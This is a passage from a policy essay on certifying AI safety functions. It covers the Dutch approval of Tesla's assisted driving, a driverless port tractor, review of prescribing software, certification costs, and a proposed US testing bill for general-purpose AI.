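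The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) set out a fuller case in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). It cites American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems EU law already requires. US authorities were investigating whether Tesla's software ran red lights and failed to warn drivers when glare blinded its cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC also objected that a vote held in private would in effect set policy for every maker, because approval would oblige the European Commission to start changing the general rules.

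ETSC sent RDW a list of questions, including whether it had tested the system at night, how the car responds to a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overconfidence that develops over weeks or months. A public assurance case would answer such questions. The last may be the most important. The National Research Council's committee argued that if a system is safe only when people behave in a certain way, the evidence should include how likely they are to do so. Popa reports that American owners have defeated Tesla's driver monitoring with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves.

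The mileage figures RDW has published show little about how safe the system is. Its assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of driving in Europe. At the American death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would kill somebody in only about one in 80 tests of that length. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", but RDW doesn't say which incidents it counts as relevant. A record of no injuries would be encouraging, since American drivers would injure about a dozen people over that distance, but the record reflects the drivers' corrections as well as the software's decisions.

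The examination also raised questions about independence. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes correspondence that Reuters obtained. Makers must pay for these reviews, and in April 2025 Tesla withheld payment of a €365,000 bill until RDW accounted for its employees' hours. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its work. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough and that an inspector needn't travel to watch the tests. RDW offered to watch some of them remotely.

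Tesla had also shown regulators its own flattering safety figures. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that independent researchers regarded them as misleading marketing. RDW said it hadn't relied on them. Norway's road authority confirmed that the Dutch data made the cars look less safe than the statistics on Tesla's website did. This supports RDW's account and illustrates why an examiner shouldn't accept a maker's figures.

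Scrutiny by other countries seems to have improved Tesla's driver-assistance software. RDW had approved software that could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden and France raised concerns about speeding, and Germany agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10% (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Tesla then asked for the lower margin, and RDW approved it in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, this cut the software's top speed from 120 km/h to 88 km/h.

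France refused in July to support EU authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology but changed its mind in early December, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). This brought the number of countries in favour to 13, two short of the 15 needed, according to 송's *테슬라 FSD, 프랑스가 7월 거부 뒤 12월 찬성 선회…EU 승인까지 2개국 남았다* (2026). The vote is due on 15 December 2026. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission wants further safety changes before it grants approval.

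RDW may well have worked carefully, and its approval is much more than a formality. But people outside the authorities can't check that work, so they have to trust RDW much as Americans have to trust the manufacturer. If other countries accept one authority's approval without doing their own tests, any mistake it made also affects them.

### A port tractor and a prescribing program

Certifiers have begun to approve machines in which AI performs a safety function. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that the German certification company TÜV SÜD has certified a driverless tractor that tows goods around ports and logistics yards, using driving software from the British company Oxa. TÜV SÜD examined how the tractor detects obstacles, avoids collisions and is protected against cyberattack. It says this is the first machine it has certified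 in which AI performs safety functions.

The certificate anticipates the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, makers can't simply declare machinery safe if its safety functions rely on machine learning. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess the machinery before it is sold in the EU. This puts the fifth step of the argument from delegation into law for one class of machines.

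A port is an easier place to begin than a city street, because the operator can keep the public out and train the people who work there. The first certified tractors are going to Dubai, where EU approval isn't legally required for sale, which suggests the certificate may also have commercial value. There is no accident record yet to show whether the examination found the right problems.

Utah is testing an approach closer to a medical apprenticeship, in which doctors review the first decisions made by prescribing software. This resembles the IDA's evidence-based licence, whose scope widens as evidence builds up.

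Early reviews of this kind can support only modest claims. If doctors check the prescriptions for 100 patients and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of prescriptions are bad. If they check 500 patients and still find none, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it wouldn't be for heart drugs. The results also depend on how carefully the doctors look. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not examine the next one closely, and may miss a wrong diagnosis if the software has left out the symptom that would reveal it.

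### What certification costs

Certification can be very expensive. The American company General Atomics spent $500 million over 11 years to have the Protector, a large drone it builds for the Royal Air Force, certified to a NATO safety standard, according to the head of its aircraft business (Sprenger 2025, *General Atomics touts UK breakthrough in drone airspace integration*). Britain's Military Aviation Authority certified the drone in April 2025, so it may now fly over populated areas, which military drones normally have to avoid.

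This is the company's own figure, and it probably includes much of the engineering needed to make the drone safe enough, as well as tests and paperwork. Sprenger notes that designers of military drones traditionally gave little thought to avoiding collisions or to backup propulsion. Spending on such features makes a drone safer whether or not anyone certifies it. The examiner's fee can be much smaller. RDW's disputed bill for five months of work was €365,000, a tiny sum for a large carmaker.

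Certification is a heavier burden when fewer products share its cost. A cost of $500 million comes to $5 million each for 100 drones, but $500 each for a million cars. High fixed costs therefore favour big manufacturers and could keep out a start-up with a safer design. Mutual recognition reduces the burden because one certificate can serve several countries. The NATO standard is meant to work this way among the alliance's members, as Dutch approval does within the EU.

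Spending more doesn't guarantee a better examination. Jackson reports that Microsoft paid more for an official security certificate for its operating systems than for its own security measures, but believed the certificate was far less effective. Microsoft was not a neutral judge, but the example fits Jackson's complaint that some standards demand the same dated techniques everywhere instead of letting developers concentrate on the most dangerous parts of a system.

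### General-purpose AI

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed similar checks for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing such a model. The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so the programme would not amount to type approval. Examiners would find it hard to write an explicit claim for such a model, because people use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and control other programs, whereas the delivery robot's claim covers 40 junctions in dry weather. They would probably have to test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, and leave the model's reliability in any one job to whoever certifies that use.
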